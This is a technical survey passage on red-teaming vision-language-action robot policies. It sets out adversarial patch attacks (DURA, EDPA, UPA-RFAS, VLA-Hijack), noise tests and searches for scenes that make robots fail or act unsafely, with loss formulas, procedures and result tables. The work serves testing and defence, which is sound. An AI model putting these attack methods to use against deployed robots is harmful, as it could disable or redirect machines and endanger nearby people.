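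Each update takes two rollouts, so 500 updates require 1,000 attacked rollouts for each combination of policy and task, plus unattacked ones for comparison. The search took about a week on one data-centre graphics card. Average success fell by between 31.2 and 39.9 percentage points for $\pi_0$ and another policy, RDT, in easy and cluttered scenes. Yang and colleagues report no test with a plain sphere, so part of that drop might occur with any unfamiliar ball on the table.

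The search is practical only in simulation, where the program can repaint the sphere instantly. On a real robot, each of the 1,000 attempts would need a newly printed texture. DURA pastes patches into recorded frames, so only the finished patch has to be printed.

### Image noise and mismatched instructions

A tester should check whether the policy withstands simple noise before running an attack that takes hundreds of thousands of queries. In November 2025, Yan and colleagues published VLA-Fool, a set of attacks on a fine-tuned OpenVLA model. It includes noise tests that alter the whole camera image without any search.

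| Noise | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (small random changes everywhere) | 21.4% | 86.7% | 19.1% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
| Speckle (stronger in bright areas) | 33.3% | 87.0% | 45.2% | 50.0% | 53.8% |
| Salt-and-pepper (scattered black and white pixels) | 76.2% | 96.7% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 84.9% |

On OpenVLA, salt-and-pepper noise made about as many rollouts fail as DURA's black-box patch. But an attacker needs control of the camera feed to add this noise, and only a printed picture to use DURA's patch. Noise confined to a patch is much weaker, and had almost no effect on Long in Wang and colleagues' tests.

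The paper gives no failure rates without an attack to compare these with. In the tests by Han and colleagues, OpenVLA failed 15.3% of Spatial rollouts and 20.8% of Goal rollouts without a patch, so the 21.4% and 19.1% under Gaussian noise may reflect little or no damage. In Long, the limit of 200 steps could account for many of the failures. The rates in Object are harder to dismiss, perhaps because the robot has to recognise a particular grocery item. The samples are also small. The percentages fit totals of 24 to 42 rollouts per suite, so a gap of ten points may represent only three or four rollouts. For speckle noise, the paper's text gives an average of 83.3%, but the results for the four suites support the 53.8% in its table.

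VLA-Fool also includes mismatched pairs of images and instructions, which made between 95.6% and 100% of rollouts fail. Yan and colleagues describe an attack that changes both inputs to disrupt how the model matches parts of the image to words in the instruction. This requires access to internal activations, so the attack as described is not black-box. Their results are arranged by pairs of different suites, which suggests that they combined scenes from one suite with instructions from another. A robot told to move an object that isn't on the table cannot succeed, however robust its policy is. They report that the robot occasionally succeeded when the altered pair still resembled the original task, which fits this explanation. These pairs fail the validity rule, and a better test of such inputs would be whether the robot stops safely.

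### When a query attack is the right test

A query attack suits a policy that runs on a server and accepts images from customers, because an outside attacker would have the same access as a customer. It also suits an evaluator who can query a policy but not inspect it. A developer who holds the weights should start with gradients, which gave stronger patches on OpenVLA in much less time. If a gradient attack succeeds and a query attack fails, the policy is still vulnerable but harder to attack without the weights.

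Many robots don't have an interface that allows this attack. If the policy accepts images only from its own camera, the attacker can't paste in 2,048 candidate patches. If the robot reveals only whether it finished the task, the loss is much less detailed, and the attack could need many more queries. In the classifier attacks, hiding the probabilities raised the number of queries more than 200-fold. An operator can also filter the images or limit the number of queries.

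Randomness in the policy can make the estimate inaccurate even when the interface is open. Suppose each loss in the one-dimensional example has a random error of about 0.1. With probes at 1.1 and 0.9, the estimated slope of 2 has a typical error of 0.7. Probes at 1.5 and 0.5 reduce that error to 0.14, but on a less regular curve they would miss detail. For a flow-matching policy, a tester can fix the random seed or average several predictions per image. The tester should also evaluate every candidate patch on the same frames. Otherwise, a patch may score well only because its frames were easy.

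Probes can also become too small to be useful. Yang and colleagues start by changing each colour value by 0.01, which is about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image if the scale runs from 0 to 1. They then reduce this amount by multiplying it by 0.95. If they do this at every update, the two opposite textures differ by less than one brightness step after 32 updates, and most of the difference between two rollouts would then be due to chance. A tester can check for this by running the same texture twice and seeing whether the losses differ as much as those of two opposite probes.

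A patch may also fit the recorded frames too closely. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows this with gradient-based attacks that try to make the robot carry out a different task. In one scene, three perturbations matched the target actions on recorded images better than a fourth did, but only the fourth succeeded when the robot moved. The recordings came from an ordinary run of the target task, but a robot under attack drifts to positions that the recordings don't contain. Ye and colleagues built the fourth perturbation by repeatedly running the attack, computing the actions the policy would output from the new positions if given the target task's instruction, and using those actions as the next targets.

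DURA is less exposed to this problem when the target is to stand still, because the target action is the same in every frame and a stalled arm reaches few new positions. When the target is a movement, the tester should hold back some frames, measure the loss on them during the search, and stop when it no longer falls. The tester can then add images from rollouts with the current patch in view to the next batch. The tester still needs to try the final patch from starting scenes not used in the search. Xia and colleagues chose each texture using one starting scene per task and tested it on three others.

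## Carrying a patch over from one model to another

An attacker who cannot query the victim can still build a patch using the gradients of a surrogate model. The patch will work only if what it disturbs in the surrogate also exists in the victim. The main design choice is therefore which part of the surrogate to attack.

### Patches aimed at actions

The patch attacks that Wang and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025 aim at the model's final output, the action. Three of their losses recur in later work:

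- UADA (untargeted action discrepancy attack) pushes the predicted action as far as possible from the correct one.
- UPA (untargeted position-aware attack) disturbs only the three numbers that move the gripper's position, and takes both the direction and the size of the error into account.
- TMA (targeted manipulation attack) pulls chosen numbers towards values that the attacker has picked.

Wang and colleagues also ran a small test of whether patches built on OpenVLA transfer to LLaRA, a different VLA model. They built the patches on two OpenVLA models, one fine-tuned on LIBERO's Long suite and one trained on real-robot recordings, and pasted them into the top-left corner of LLaRA's input images. LLaRA performed four levels of tasks in another simulator, VIMA. Averaged over the levels, it failed 27.2% of the time without a patch and between 32.5% and 37.0% with one, depending on the attack.

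That is a rise of five to ten points, which shows weak transfer at most. The table has no clean-patch control, so some of the rise might occur with any unfamiliar square in the corner. The paper's text also contradicts its table about which attack did best on three of the four levels.

*VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this weak transfer to optimising patches on action errors. Models encode actions differently, and the distribution of those actions depends on the robot's body and the training data. A patch optimised on action errors can succeed by exploiting quirks in how one model turns visual input into action tokens, which another model will not share.

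Visual features, the lists of numbers that the encoder computes for each small square of the image, are a more promising target. Many VLA models take their encoders from the same public models, and any policy needs some representation of the arm and the objects, whatever its action format. A loss on features also works for flow-matching policies, whereas the ICCV attacks need action tokens to compute theirs. (Anyone can still paste a finished patch in front of a flow-matching policy.)

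### EDPA

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, built the embedding disruption patch attack (EDPA) on this idea. It uses the weights that encode the image and the words of the instruction, but not the language model that combines them or the part that produces actions. Let $p_i$ be the features of image square $i$ without the patch, $p'_i$ its features with the patch in view, and $w_j$ the features of word $j$. In each of 50,000 iterations, the program pastes the patch into 16 images, encodes them with and without it, and changes the patch to increase two losses:

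$$L_{\text{patch}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\cos(p_i,p'_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(p_i,p'_j)/\tau)},$$

$$L_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\bigl|\cos(p_i,w_j)-\cos(p'_i,w_j)\bigr|.$$

The first loss grows when a square resembles other squares at least as much as it resembles its own earlier version. The second grows when the match between squares and words changes, for example when the features of the bowl no longer fit the word "bowl". The first has a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2. Both cover the whole image, so the patch increases them most by also disturbing squares that it doesn't cover.

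The table averages the failure rates over the four LIBERO suites.

| Victim | No patch | Random-noise patch | EDPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% |
| $\pi_0$ | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% |

Xu and colleagues made separate patches for each of the three models using that model's own encoder, and for OpenVLA-OFT and $\pi_0$ they made one patch for each camera. These results therefore don't show whether a patch made for one model works on another. "Model-agnostic" here means that the same method for making patches works on many models.

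The patches developed shapes like a robot arm on all three models, although neither loss includes a term for this. The shapes may be a clue to what transfers between models. Xu and colleagues suspect that the encoders have overfitted to the arm's appearance, because the arm fills much of almost every third-person training image. They suggest that $\pi_0$ was more robust because its training included wrist-camera images from the start.

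### UPA-RFAS

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, designed UPA-RFAS for transfer from a single surrogate. They first checked whether different policies represent images in related ways. A single linear map from the surrogate's features to the victim's explained about 65% of the variation. If $\Delta z$ is the change that a patch causes in the surrogate's features and $\Delta g$ the change in the victim's, they prove that

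$$\lVert \Delta g \rVert_2 \;\geq\; \sigma_{\min}\,\lVert \Delta z \rVert_2 - \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits the part that the linear map misses and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the factor for the direction that the map shrinks most. A large disturbance in the surrogate should then cause one in the victim.

The bound gives the method only weak support, so the case for the method has to rest on its results. Lu and colleagues found near-perfect agreement along the strongest shared directions, but $\sigma_{\min}$ depends on the weakest one. It could be close to zero, in which case the bound guarantees almost nothing. A change in features also does not necessarily make the robot fail.

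One round of the procedure goes as follows:

1. The program pastes the current patch into two training images at a random position and angle.
2. Over eight steps, it adds faint noise to the images that makes the patch less effective.
3. It holds the noise fixed and improves the patch over 50 steps, so that the patch has to work in spite of the noise.

The program runs 2,000 rounds. The noise simulates a surrogate hardened against attack. In earlier work on image classifiers, attacks built on slightly hardened models transferred better, but hardening a whole VLA model would take far too much compute.

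The loss in the third step has three parts. The feature part pushes the image's features away from their clean values, much as EDPA does. The attention part makes the words that attend most to the image attend to the patch. The semantic part moves the patch's features closer to those of phrases such as "pick up" or "left" and away from those of the robot's instruction.

The next table gives average success rates on LIBERO for patches built on OpenVLA. "Best older patch" is the most damaging of six variants of the ICCV attacks. The last two columns are for patches built on real-robot recordings but tested in simulation like the others.

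| Victim | No patch | Best older patch | UPA-RFAS | Best older patch, real images | UPA-RFAS, real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 98.25% | 41.25% | 5.75% | 65.00% | 40.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per suite | 97.00% | 60.75% | 43.50% | 84.50% | 61.50% |
| $\pi_0$ | 92.00% | 88.50% | 86.00% | 89.00% | 83.50% |

The fall from 98.25% to 5.75% is the strongest result, and the victim was closely related to the surrogate. Even within the OpenVLA family, the size of the drop depended on how the victim was fine-tuned. Success fell by 92.5 points for the model tuned on all suites together and by 53.5 for the models tuned separately. Among the separate models, the one for Long was vulnerable to almost every patch, and four of the six older patches also left it with only 3% or 4% success. On the other three suites, UPA-RFAS left 57% success, compared with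 about 80% for those four patches.

The same method lowered $\pi_0$'s score by six points, or by 8.5 with real images. Lu and colleagues did not test an unoptimised patch on any of these victim models, so it is unknown how much of the drop comes from the optimisation.

The ablations suggest that the feature loss accounts for nearly all of the patch's effect. Without it, task success on the separately tuned models rose from 61.5% to 85.75%. Removing the noise, the attention part or the semantic part raised success by only 0.75 to 2 points, which is well within chance for 400 rollouts. The semantic part can even weaken the attack. Task success was 71.25% when the target phrases were only verbs and 75% when they were only directions, compared with 63.5% when the patch had no semantic part.

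### VLA-Hijack

Fu and colleagues made the arm-like shapes the basis of an attack. They argue that a policy must locate its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement, and that this step is common to models with very different action formats. Their patch is meant to hide the real arm from the model and take its place:

1. **Find the arm.** The program reads from the surrogate's encoder which squares receive the most attention, and gives these up to three times the weight of the others. Fu and colleagues take the high-attention squares to be mainly the arm.
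2. **Suppress it.** The program changes the patch so that the features of the whole image, and especially of the heavily weighted squares, stop resembling their clean versions.
3. **Imitate it.** It also pulls the features under the patch towards those of an arm. For five steps the target is a set of words such as "robot", "arm" and "claw", for the next five it is the average features of the real arm in a clean image, and so on in turn.

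With $z_i$ and $z'_i$ for the features of square $i$ without and with the patch, and $W_i$ for its weight, the program minimises

$$\frac{\sum_i W_i \cos(z_i, z'_i)}{\sum_i W_i} + 0.2\,L_{\text{imitate}}.$$

The surrogate was an OpenVLA model fine-tuned on Spatial. Fu and colleagues tried the patch on 11 other models, with 500 rollouts each, and report an average failure rate of 61.6%, compared with 37.5% for the best version of UADA. The average conceals large differences between families, which become visible when the victims are grouped:

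| Victims | No patch | Random noise | Picture of an arm | Best UADA | VLA-Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, three other suites | 28.7% | 33.5% | 44.7% | 96.2% | 99.9% |
| UniVLA, four suites | 5.1% | 6.9% | 10.3% | 18.4% | 73.6% |
| CronusVLA, four suites | 8.3% | 9.6% | 10.0% | 12.7% | 21.1% |

The older attack was already almost perfect against other OpenVLA models, so these three victims raise both averages but are not a hard test. VLA-Hijack's real improvement is against UniVLA. Patches built on UniVLA models also worked against OpenVLA, making between 63% and nearly 100% of rollouts fail. CronusVLA resisted patches from both.

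Fu and colleagues claim an even larger advantage when patches are built on real-robot images, with an average failure rate of 63.7% against 21.0% for the best older patch. But the older attacks seem to have been run below their full strength. Real-image UADA patches made only 36% of OpenVLA rollouts fail in this study, while Lu and colleagues and Han and colleagues both report failures in essentially all rollouts. One possible reason is that Fu and colleagues optimised for 500 steps, while Wang and colleagues used 2,000. The comparison using simulated images is more reliable, because UADA performed as expected on OpenVLA there.

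Evidence from another group supports the role of the arm. Wang, Li and Xu (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, found that UADA patches produce robot-like features at the patch's location, while VLA-Hijack weakens those at the real arm. When they forced a UADA patch to leave the real arm's features intact, it did little more harm than random noise. Adding an unoptimised picture of a second robot arm to the scene cut OpenVLA's success from 68% to 4%. The plain arm picture in Fu and colleagues' test did far less damage, perhaps because it had to fit into a patch covering 5% of the image.

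### Within and across model families

UniVLA and OpenVLA have different action formats, so Fu and colleagues count transfer between them as transfer across architectures. But *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) traces both models to Prismatic-7B, a public vision-language model, and $\pi_{0.5}$ to another, PaliGemma-3B. Pang and colleagues built patches using only the ancestor, without a surrogate robot policy. The patches lowered the success of policies derived from that ancestor, and the effect was greatest when the attacker had the right one. The effect nearly vanished when fine-tuning had greatly changed the inherited features or when the policy used flow matching.

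Shared ancestry therefore predicts transfer better than a model's name or action format does. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) supports this, reporting that two driving models that both use the public image encoder CLIP behaved alike when patches were moved between models. Shared ancestry does not guarantee transfer, though. CronusVLA adapts single-frame, action-token policies like OpenVLA to use several frames and output continuous actions, but it was still hard to attack with patches made on OpenVLA.

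The $\pi$ models are the clearest example of a target from a different family. Han and colleagues also tried UPA-RFAS on $\pi_0$-FAST, where their query attack DURA had made every rollout fail. The policy failed 14.5% of rollouts without a patch, 20.8% with an ordinary picture and 26.0% with the UPA-RFAS patch. Optimising the patch therefore raised the failure rate about five percentage points above that of an ordinary picture. If each suite had 100 rollouts, as its whole-number percentages suggest, this difference is only about twice the typical chance error.

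The 26.0% is credible as a measurement. It is a rise of 11.5 points over no patch, which is more than the 6 to 8.5 points that Lu and colleagues reported for their own method on $\pi_0$. The two papers do not contradict each other, because the strong result in one was measured on a relative of the surrogate and the weak result in the other on a distant model.

As a comparison of methods, the test was unfair to UPA-RFAS. The table lists both attacks as black-box, but DURA tuned its patch on the victim model, while UPA-RFAS is designed to work without queries. Han and colleagues also don't name the surrogate used to build the UPA-RFAS patch, and that choice could matter a great deal. A matching test would apply a DURA patch built on OpenVLA to $\pi_0$-FAST without further queries.

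UPA-RFAS might still have failed with a better surrogate, however. Wang, Li and Xu optimised patches for $\pi_0$ using only images from Spatial, then tested them on all four suites. These patches had to transfer to new tasks but not to a new model family.

| Patch made for $\pi_0$ | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% | 93% | 85% | 92% |
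| EDPA | 72% | 95% | 94% | 65% | 82% |
| UPA-RFAS | 53% | 97% | 85% | 70% | 76% |
| VLA-Hijack | 12% | 25% | 40% | 8% | 21% |

UPA-RFAS left $\pi_0$ with 76% success even here, so differences between model families cannot be the only reason for its weak results on the $\pi$ models. Its design also seems poorly suited to attacking them. VLA-Hijack works much better against them, so flow matching alone does not protect a policy from patches. None of these studies shows a patch built on OpenVLA or related models doing comparable damage to a $\pi$ model.

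### Redirecting a robot by transfer

It is even harder to make a robot carry out the attacker's task with a transferred patch. The closed-loop attack that Ye and colleagues published in October 2026 needs the victim's weights and gradients, so in that form it is not a black-box attack. However, they also took finished patches from InstructVLA, a policy that writes out its reasoning before it acts, and tested them on a variant that skips the reasoning and receives the state of the robot's joints.

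On the original model, the best patch redirected 72.8% of rollouts in the object layouts used to build it and 53.6% in new layouts. On the variant, the figures were 12.0% and 8.0%, and the robot's path stayed closer on average to the user's task than to the attacker's. A tester without the weights therefore cannot rely on this attack, even against a model closely related to the surrogate. Redirection probably transfers poorly because it requires a long series of particular movements, whereas almost any serious disturbance can cause a failure. The test counted only completed redirections, so it does not show how often the patch caused ordinary failures.

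### Running a transfer test

A transfer test is the natural choice for a robot that accepts images only from its own camera and reveals no predicted actions. It requires no queries, and the tester optimises the patch once and can then reuse it on any number of tasks and policies, with only the rollouts left to run. A success is strong evidence of a practical risk, because it shows that an outsider could do the same after downloading a public model.

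The surrogate should share the victim's ancestor if the tester can identify it. The tester should run the patch on the surrogate first, since a patch that fails there can't be used to test transfer. The tester should then run a control on the victim, with a clean patch in the same positions. This control matters most when positions are random, as in Pang and colleagues' tests, where a plain grey square lowered OpenVLA's success from 69% to 48%. The tester should average results for the surrogate's relatives separately from those for unrelated models.

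A failed transfer proves much less than a successful one. The patch may have been too small. When Lu and colleagues enlarged theirs from 5% to 10% of the image, the success rate of the separately tuned OpenVLA-OFT models fell from 61.5% to 20.75%. The surrogate may have been too different from the victim, or the patch's design may have been wrong for the victim, as UPA-RFAS was for $\pi_0$. On a robot with several cameras, the patch may not have appeared in the view that mattered. An attacker who can query the victim may still have no difficulty, as DURA's result on $\pi_0$-FAST shows.

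## Searching for scenes in which the robot fails

A few dozen numbers can describe a whole tabletop scene, far fewer than the thousands of colour values in a patch. They give the positions of the objects, lamp and camera, and the colour of the table. By changing them, an attacker or tester can make a policy fail without rewording the instruction or designing a pattern. Most of these searches run in simulation, where a program can rebuild the scene before every rollout.

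### Hostile scenes and unlucky ones

Someone could move a bowl to the edge of the table to make the robot fail, or leave it there by accident. The scene is the same, so the tester has to decide which case the search should represent. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks that help with this decision. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of meeting scene $x$ in normal use.

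- Falsification looks for any scene in which the system fails.
- Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failing scene with the highest $p(x)$.
- Failure probability estimation computes how often the system would fail if scenes occurred with their normal frequencies, $P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\mathbb{1}\{\text{failure in } x\}\right]$.

Falsification suits the study of an adversary, who can pick any scene within reach, however rare it would otherwise be. The other two tasks suit the study of failures that happen by chance, and they need an estimate of $p(x)$ from data or expert judgement. The three main methods in this section, Q-DEG, Eva-VLA and RedVLA, all do falsification. They show that failing scenes exist, but not how often a customer would meet one. Even if only one everyday scene in a thousand makes the robot fail, a good search may return hundreds of failing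 scenes.

Some changes to a scene fit only an attack or only an accident. The textured sphere of Yang and colleagues is plainly an attack, since nobody would leave such an object on a table by chance. An altered camera pose is more often an accident, such as somebody bumping the mount, since an attacker who can reach the camera could cover it instead. *ROBOGATE* (2026) searches over conditions that vary in any warehouse, such as friction, the object's weight and size, and up to five obstacles. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) searches over small changes to an object's shape, which could represent sabotage or an unfamiliar product.

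A search is better than a fixed set of scenes at finding what breaks a particular policy, but its results can't rank policies because it adapts the scenes to that one policy. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) instead fixes every change of camera, lighting, starting position and so on before any policy runs. It tests all policies on the same set, which makes it the better design for choosing between them.

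### CMA-ES

Q-DEG and Eva-VLA both use the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), an optimiser that needs only a score for each candidate. It draws candidate scenes from a bell-shaped distribution,

$$\theta \sim \mathcal{N}(m, \sigma^2 C),$$

where $m$ is the current best guess, $\sigma$ sets how widely to search, and the matrix $C$ records which parameters should vary together. After each batch, the optimiser moves $m$ towards the scenes with the best scores and stretches $C$ in the directions that led to them. If the robot tends to fail when the bowl is further left and the lamp is lower, the next batch will contain more scenes with both changes.

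For 25 parameters, $C$ has 325 separate entries to learn. For a patch of 7,500 colour values, it would have 28 million. This is one reason to use the method for scenes rather than pixels.

### Q-DEG step by step

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, introduced Q-DEG in October 2026. It applies quality diversity search, which Q-DIG uses for instructions, to scenes. The victims were $\pi_0$-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and $\pi_{0.5}$, on the ten Spatial tasks. One round has six steps:

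1. **Propose.** CMA-ES draws eight scenes, each described by 25 numbers. Six set the camera's position and angle, three the position of the light, three the colour of the table and three the colour of reflections. The other ten give the objects' positions on the table.
2. **Repair.** A proposal may contradict the instruction, for example by moving the bowl away from the plate when the task is to pick up the bowl next to the plate. A mixed-integer quadratic program, which can handle yes-or-no conditions as well as continuous numbers, finds the smallest change that makes the instruction true again.
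3. **Roll out.** The policy attempts the task four times in each scene, which gives a failure rate $\hat{P}$. If all four attempts fail, the program sets $\hat{P}$ to 0.
4. **Locate.** The program reads the victim's internal activations just before the action output at the start of each rollout, averages them, and compresses them to two numbers. These two numbers assign the scene to one cell of a 100 by 100 grid, the archive.
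5. **Score.** The scene receives a score that depends on its failure rate and on what the search has already found in that cell. CMA-ES uses the scores to adjust its distribution.
6. **Restart if stuck.** If no scene in the batch has a positive score, the search starts again from the most damaging scene in one of the occupied cells.

Step 4 makes Q-DEG only partly black-box. Its failure signal requires only rollout outcomes, but its measure of variety requires the victim's activations. An outsider could instead use a public vision model to sort scenes by their opening image. The archive would then separate scenes that look different, which may not be the scenes that the policy represents differently.

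### The scoring rule

Each cell has a threshold $t$, which starts at 0. A new scene in the cell gets the score $\hat{P} - t$, minus the squared size of any repair, and the threshold then rises:

$$t \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,t + \alpha \max(\hat{P}, t), \qquad \alpha = 0.1.$$

Suppose a scene that needed no repair has a failure rate of 0.75 and lands in an empty cell. It scores 0.75, and the cell's threshold rises to 0.075. A second scene like it in the same cell scores 0.675 and raises the threshold to 0.1425, so a third scores about 0.61. The twelfth scores only 0.24, so by then the search gains slightly more from finding a scene in an empty cell, even one with a failure rate of 0.25.

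A simpler rule would compare each scene with the best one already in its cell. The second scene would then score 0, as would every later one with the same result. With four rollouts per scene, ties would be common, and CMA-ES can't learn from a batch in which every scene has the same score.

The exception for four failures greatly affects which scenes score highest. If a scene's true failure rate is $p$, its average score in an empty cell is $p - p^4$, because all four attempts fail with probability $p^4$ and the program then replaces the score of 1 with 0. This average peaks at $p = 0.63$. A scene in which the robot fails 90% of the time averages 0.24, about the same as one in which it fails 25% of the time. Zhao and colleagues wanted scenes with at least one success because they later retrain the policy on its own successful attempts. As with Q-DIG, a tester should save the discarded failures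 and check separately whether the task is possible in those scenes.

### Q-DEG against random variation and failure-only search

Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with random variation, which drew scenes from a fixed distribution around the standard ones, and failure-only search, which used CMA-ES without the archive. They gave each method 3,200 rollouts, enough for 800 scenes, and counted the scenes in which the policy failed at least once but not every time. All three methods found hundreds of these scenes. Failure-only search found about as many as Q-DEG, except on $\pi_{0.5}$, the most robust policy, where Q-DEG found more. Random variation caused few failures in OpenVLA-OFT and $\pi_{0.5}$.

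Q-DEG's scenes were the most varied for all three policies, as measured by the average distance between the opening images according to DINOv2, a public vision model. Failure-only search tended to return many versions of a few damaging arrangements. However, DINOv2 measures how different the scenes look, so a red table and a blue table may count as very different even if the robot fails on both because the bowl is too far to the left.

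Some scenes are counted by chance. $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeds in 98.4% of rollouts in the standard scenes, so it has a 6% chance of failing at least once in four attempts. Even if the changes had no effect, about 50 of 800 scenes would be counted. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figure is about 115.

Zhao and colleagues set aside a fifth of each method's scenes and ran the unmodified policies in them again, four times per scene. The table gives the success rates, which show the size of this effect.

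| Scenes | $\pi_0$-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | $\pi_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.8% | 96.2% | 98.4% |
| From random variation | 29.2% | 56.3% | 77.4% |
| From failure-only search | 27.9% | 45.8% | 55.0% |
| From Q-DEG | 54.8% | 47.2% | 38.0% |

A scene qualified if the policy's success rate was 75% or less in the first four rollouts. When the random scenes for $\pi_{0.5}$ were tested again, the success rate averaged 77.4%, so some of the original failures were due to chance. The same policy failed much more consistently when Q-DEG's scenes were retested. However, $\pi_0$-FAST succeeded more often in Q-DEG's scenes than in either of the other two sets. That policy is so fragile that random variation already produces severe failures, and Q-DEG searches partly for variety.

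### Eva-VLA

*Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) searches for the worst version of one kind of change to the scene at a time. The three kinds are the orientation of important objects, given by three angles; the position, radius and brightness of a spot of light; and the position of an ordinary picture, such as a barcode, on the tabletop. For each kind, CMA-ES tries ten settings per round for 50 rounds. The score rises as the policy's actions move away from those in the unaltered scene, and a failed task adds a large bonus. The search needs the predicted actions as well as the outcome, but no gradients or activations.

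The next table gives average failure rates over the four LIBERO suites. In each pair, the first number is for random settings and the second for settings found by the search.

| Victim | No change | Object rotation | Light | Position of a picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5% | 56.0% / 83.0% | 38.0% / 63.0% | 33.0% / 71.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 42.0% / 68.0% | 26.0% / 48.0% | 21.0% / 56.0% |
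| UniVLA | 7.3% | 49.5% / 88.0% | 12.5% / 34.5% | 14.3% / 63.8% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 4.0% | 35.0% / 86.0% | 5.0% / 12.0% | 12.0% / 46.0% |

OpenVLA's highest failure rate is 98%, on Long with rotated objects (97.8% in the first version of the paper). It fails 46.3% of Long rollouts with nothing changed and 77% with random rotations, so searching for rotations adds 21 points over choosing them at random.

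Rotation did the most damage to every policy attacked, but the picture results matter more for other tests. An ordinary picture made $\pi_{0.5}$ fail 12% of the time when placed at random and 46% of the time in the worst position. A clean-patch control is therefore fair only if the ordinary picture is placed exactly where the attack patch was.

For $\pi_{0.5}$ on Spatial, the search ended with a narrow distribution of object rotations that caused failure in 98% of rollouts. When Liu, Ruan and colleagues made that distribution ten times wider, the failure rate fell to 18%, the same as for random rotations. An attacker who can turn the object to the right angle can therefore make the policy fail almost every time, but an accidental knock would rarely produce that angle.

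### RedVLA

A robot can also do harm while completing its task. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) adds one hazardous or fragile object to a scene, or moves an existing one, and looks for a specific unsafe event. Some events are immediate, such as grasping a knife or knocking over a wine bottle. Others involve a repeated action, such as hitting a bowl several times, or a sequence of actions, such as switching on the stove and then putting a book on it.

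A program first records the gripper's path in the normal scene and marks where the gripper travels, closes, and shakes up and down. A person then places the object in one of these regions, runs a stand-in policy, and adjusts the object by hand until the unsafe event occurs. This takes three to five minutes per scene. Finally, a reviewer checks that the task can still be done safely.

The second stage adapts the scene to the victim. If the unsafe event doesn't occur, the program finds the point $x^*$ where the gripper came closest to the object (or, for a grasping hazard, where it closed nearest to it) and moves the object's position $p$ towards that point:

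$$p_{k+1} = p_k + \alpha_k\,\frac{x^* - p_k}{\lVert x^* - p_k\rVert}.$$

The step $\alpha_k$ is 1 cm, and the program halves it if the object would overlap another object. The search stops when the event occurs or after ten rounds. The search needs only the gripper's path and the outcome, both of which an onlooker could roughly observe on a real robot.

Zhang and colleagues built 135 scenes and tested six policies. VLA-Adapter is a small policy that also comes in an improved version, Pro.

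| Victim | Unsafe event during the search | One replay of the final scene | At least once in five replays | Task completed, but unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 64.9% | 45.9% | 63.7% | 36.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 90.5% | 70.5% | 85.7% | 46.8% |
| VLA-Adapter | 89.9% | 64.3% | 81.7% | 49.9% |
| VLA-Adapter-Pro | 91.6% | 69.5% | 80.5% | 48.1% |
| $\pi_0$ | 93.2% | 57.8% | 89.3% | 57.6% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 95.5% | 59.3% | 87.7% | 63.6% |

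The first column is the paper's headline result, but the robot gets several chances to do something unsafe. The replays better estimate how dangerous a single scene is. For $\pi_{0.5}$, the hand-placed objects already caused the unsafe event in 57.0% of single trials, and the automatic adjustment raised this only to 59.3%. Much of the rise to 95.5% may therefore come from repetition. Running the same number of rollouts without moving the object would show how much the movement adds.

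The last column is more worrying. In 63.6% of its search rollouts, $\pi_{0.5}$ finished the task but also triggered the hazard, and LIBERO's own check would have recorded all of these as successes. Unsafe events also occurred on a real Franka arm, in more than 80% of the ten trials per task, with a knife on the target object or cups along the path.

Such a scene may arise by chance or be set up by an attacker. A wine bottle near the robot's path is normal in a kitchen, but a knife balanced on the rim of the target bowl looks deliberately placed.

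### Impossible scenes

A search that rewards failure will find scenes in which no policy could succeed, unless it is restricted to solvable ones. Eva-VLA lets objects take any orientation, including upside down, and Liu, Ruan and colleagues describe no check that the gripper can still pick them up. Random rotation alone raised UniVLA's failure rate on Object from 3% to 68%. Some of the added failures may come from the gripper's physical limits rather than the policy's errors. At least some of the scenes were solvable, because retraining on such scenes lowered the failure rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ under the worst rotations from 85.8% to 56.8%.

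RedVLA's reviewers checked scenes for a safe path, but some of the scenes seem to lack one. The paper's list of hazards includes target objects that the search moves progressively out of the robot's reach. In three other scenes, where the hazard is a mug, milk or water on a lit stove, none of the six policies ever completed the task. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to robots going for the wrong object. They may be right, but a person steering the arm safely through the task once would show that it can be done.

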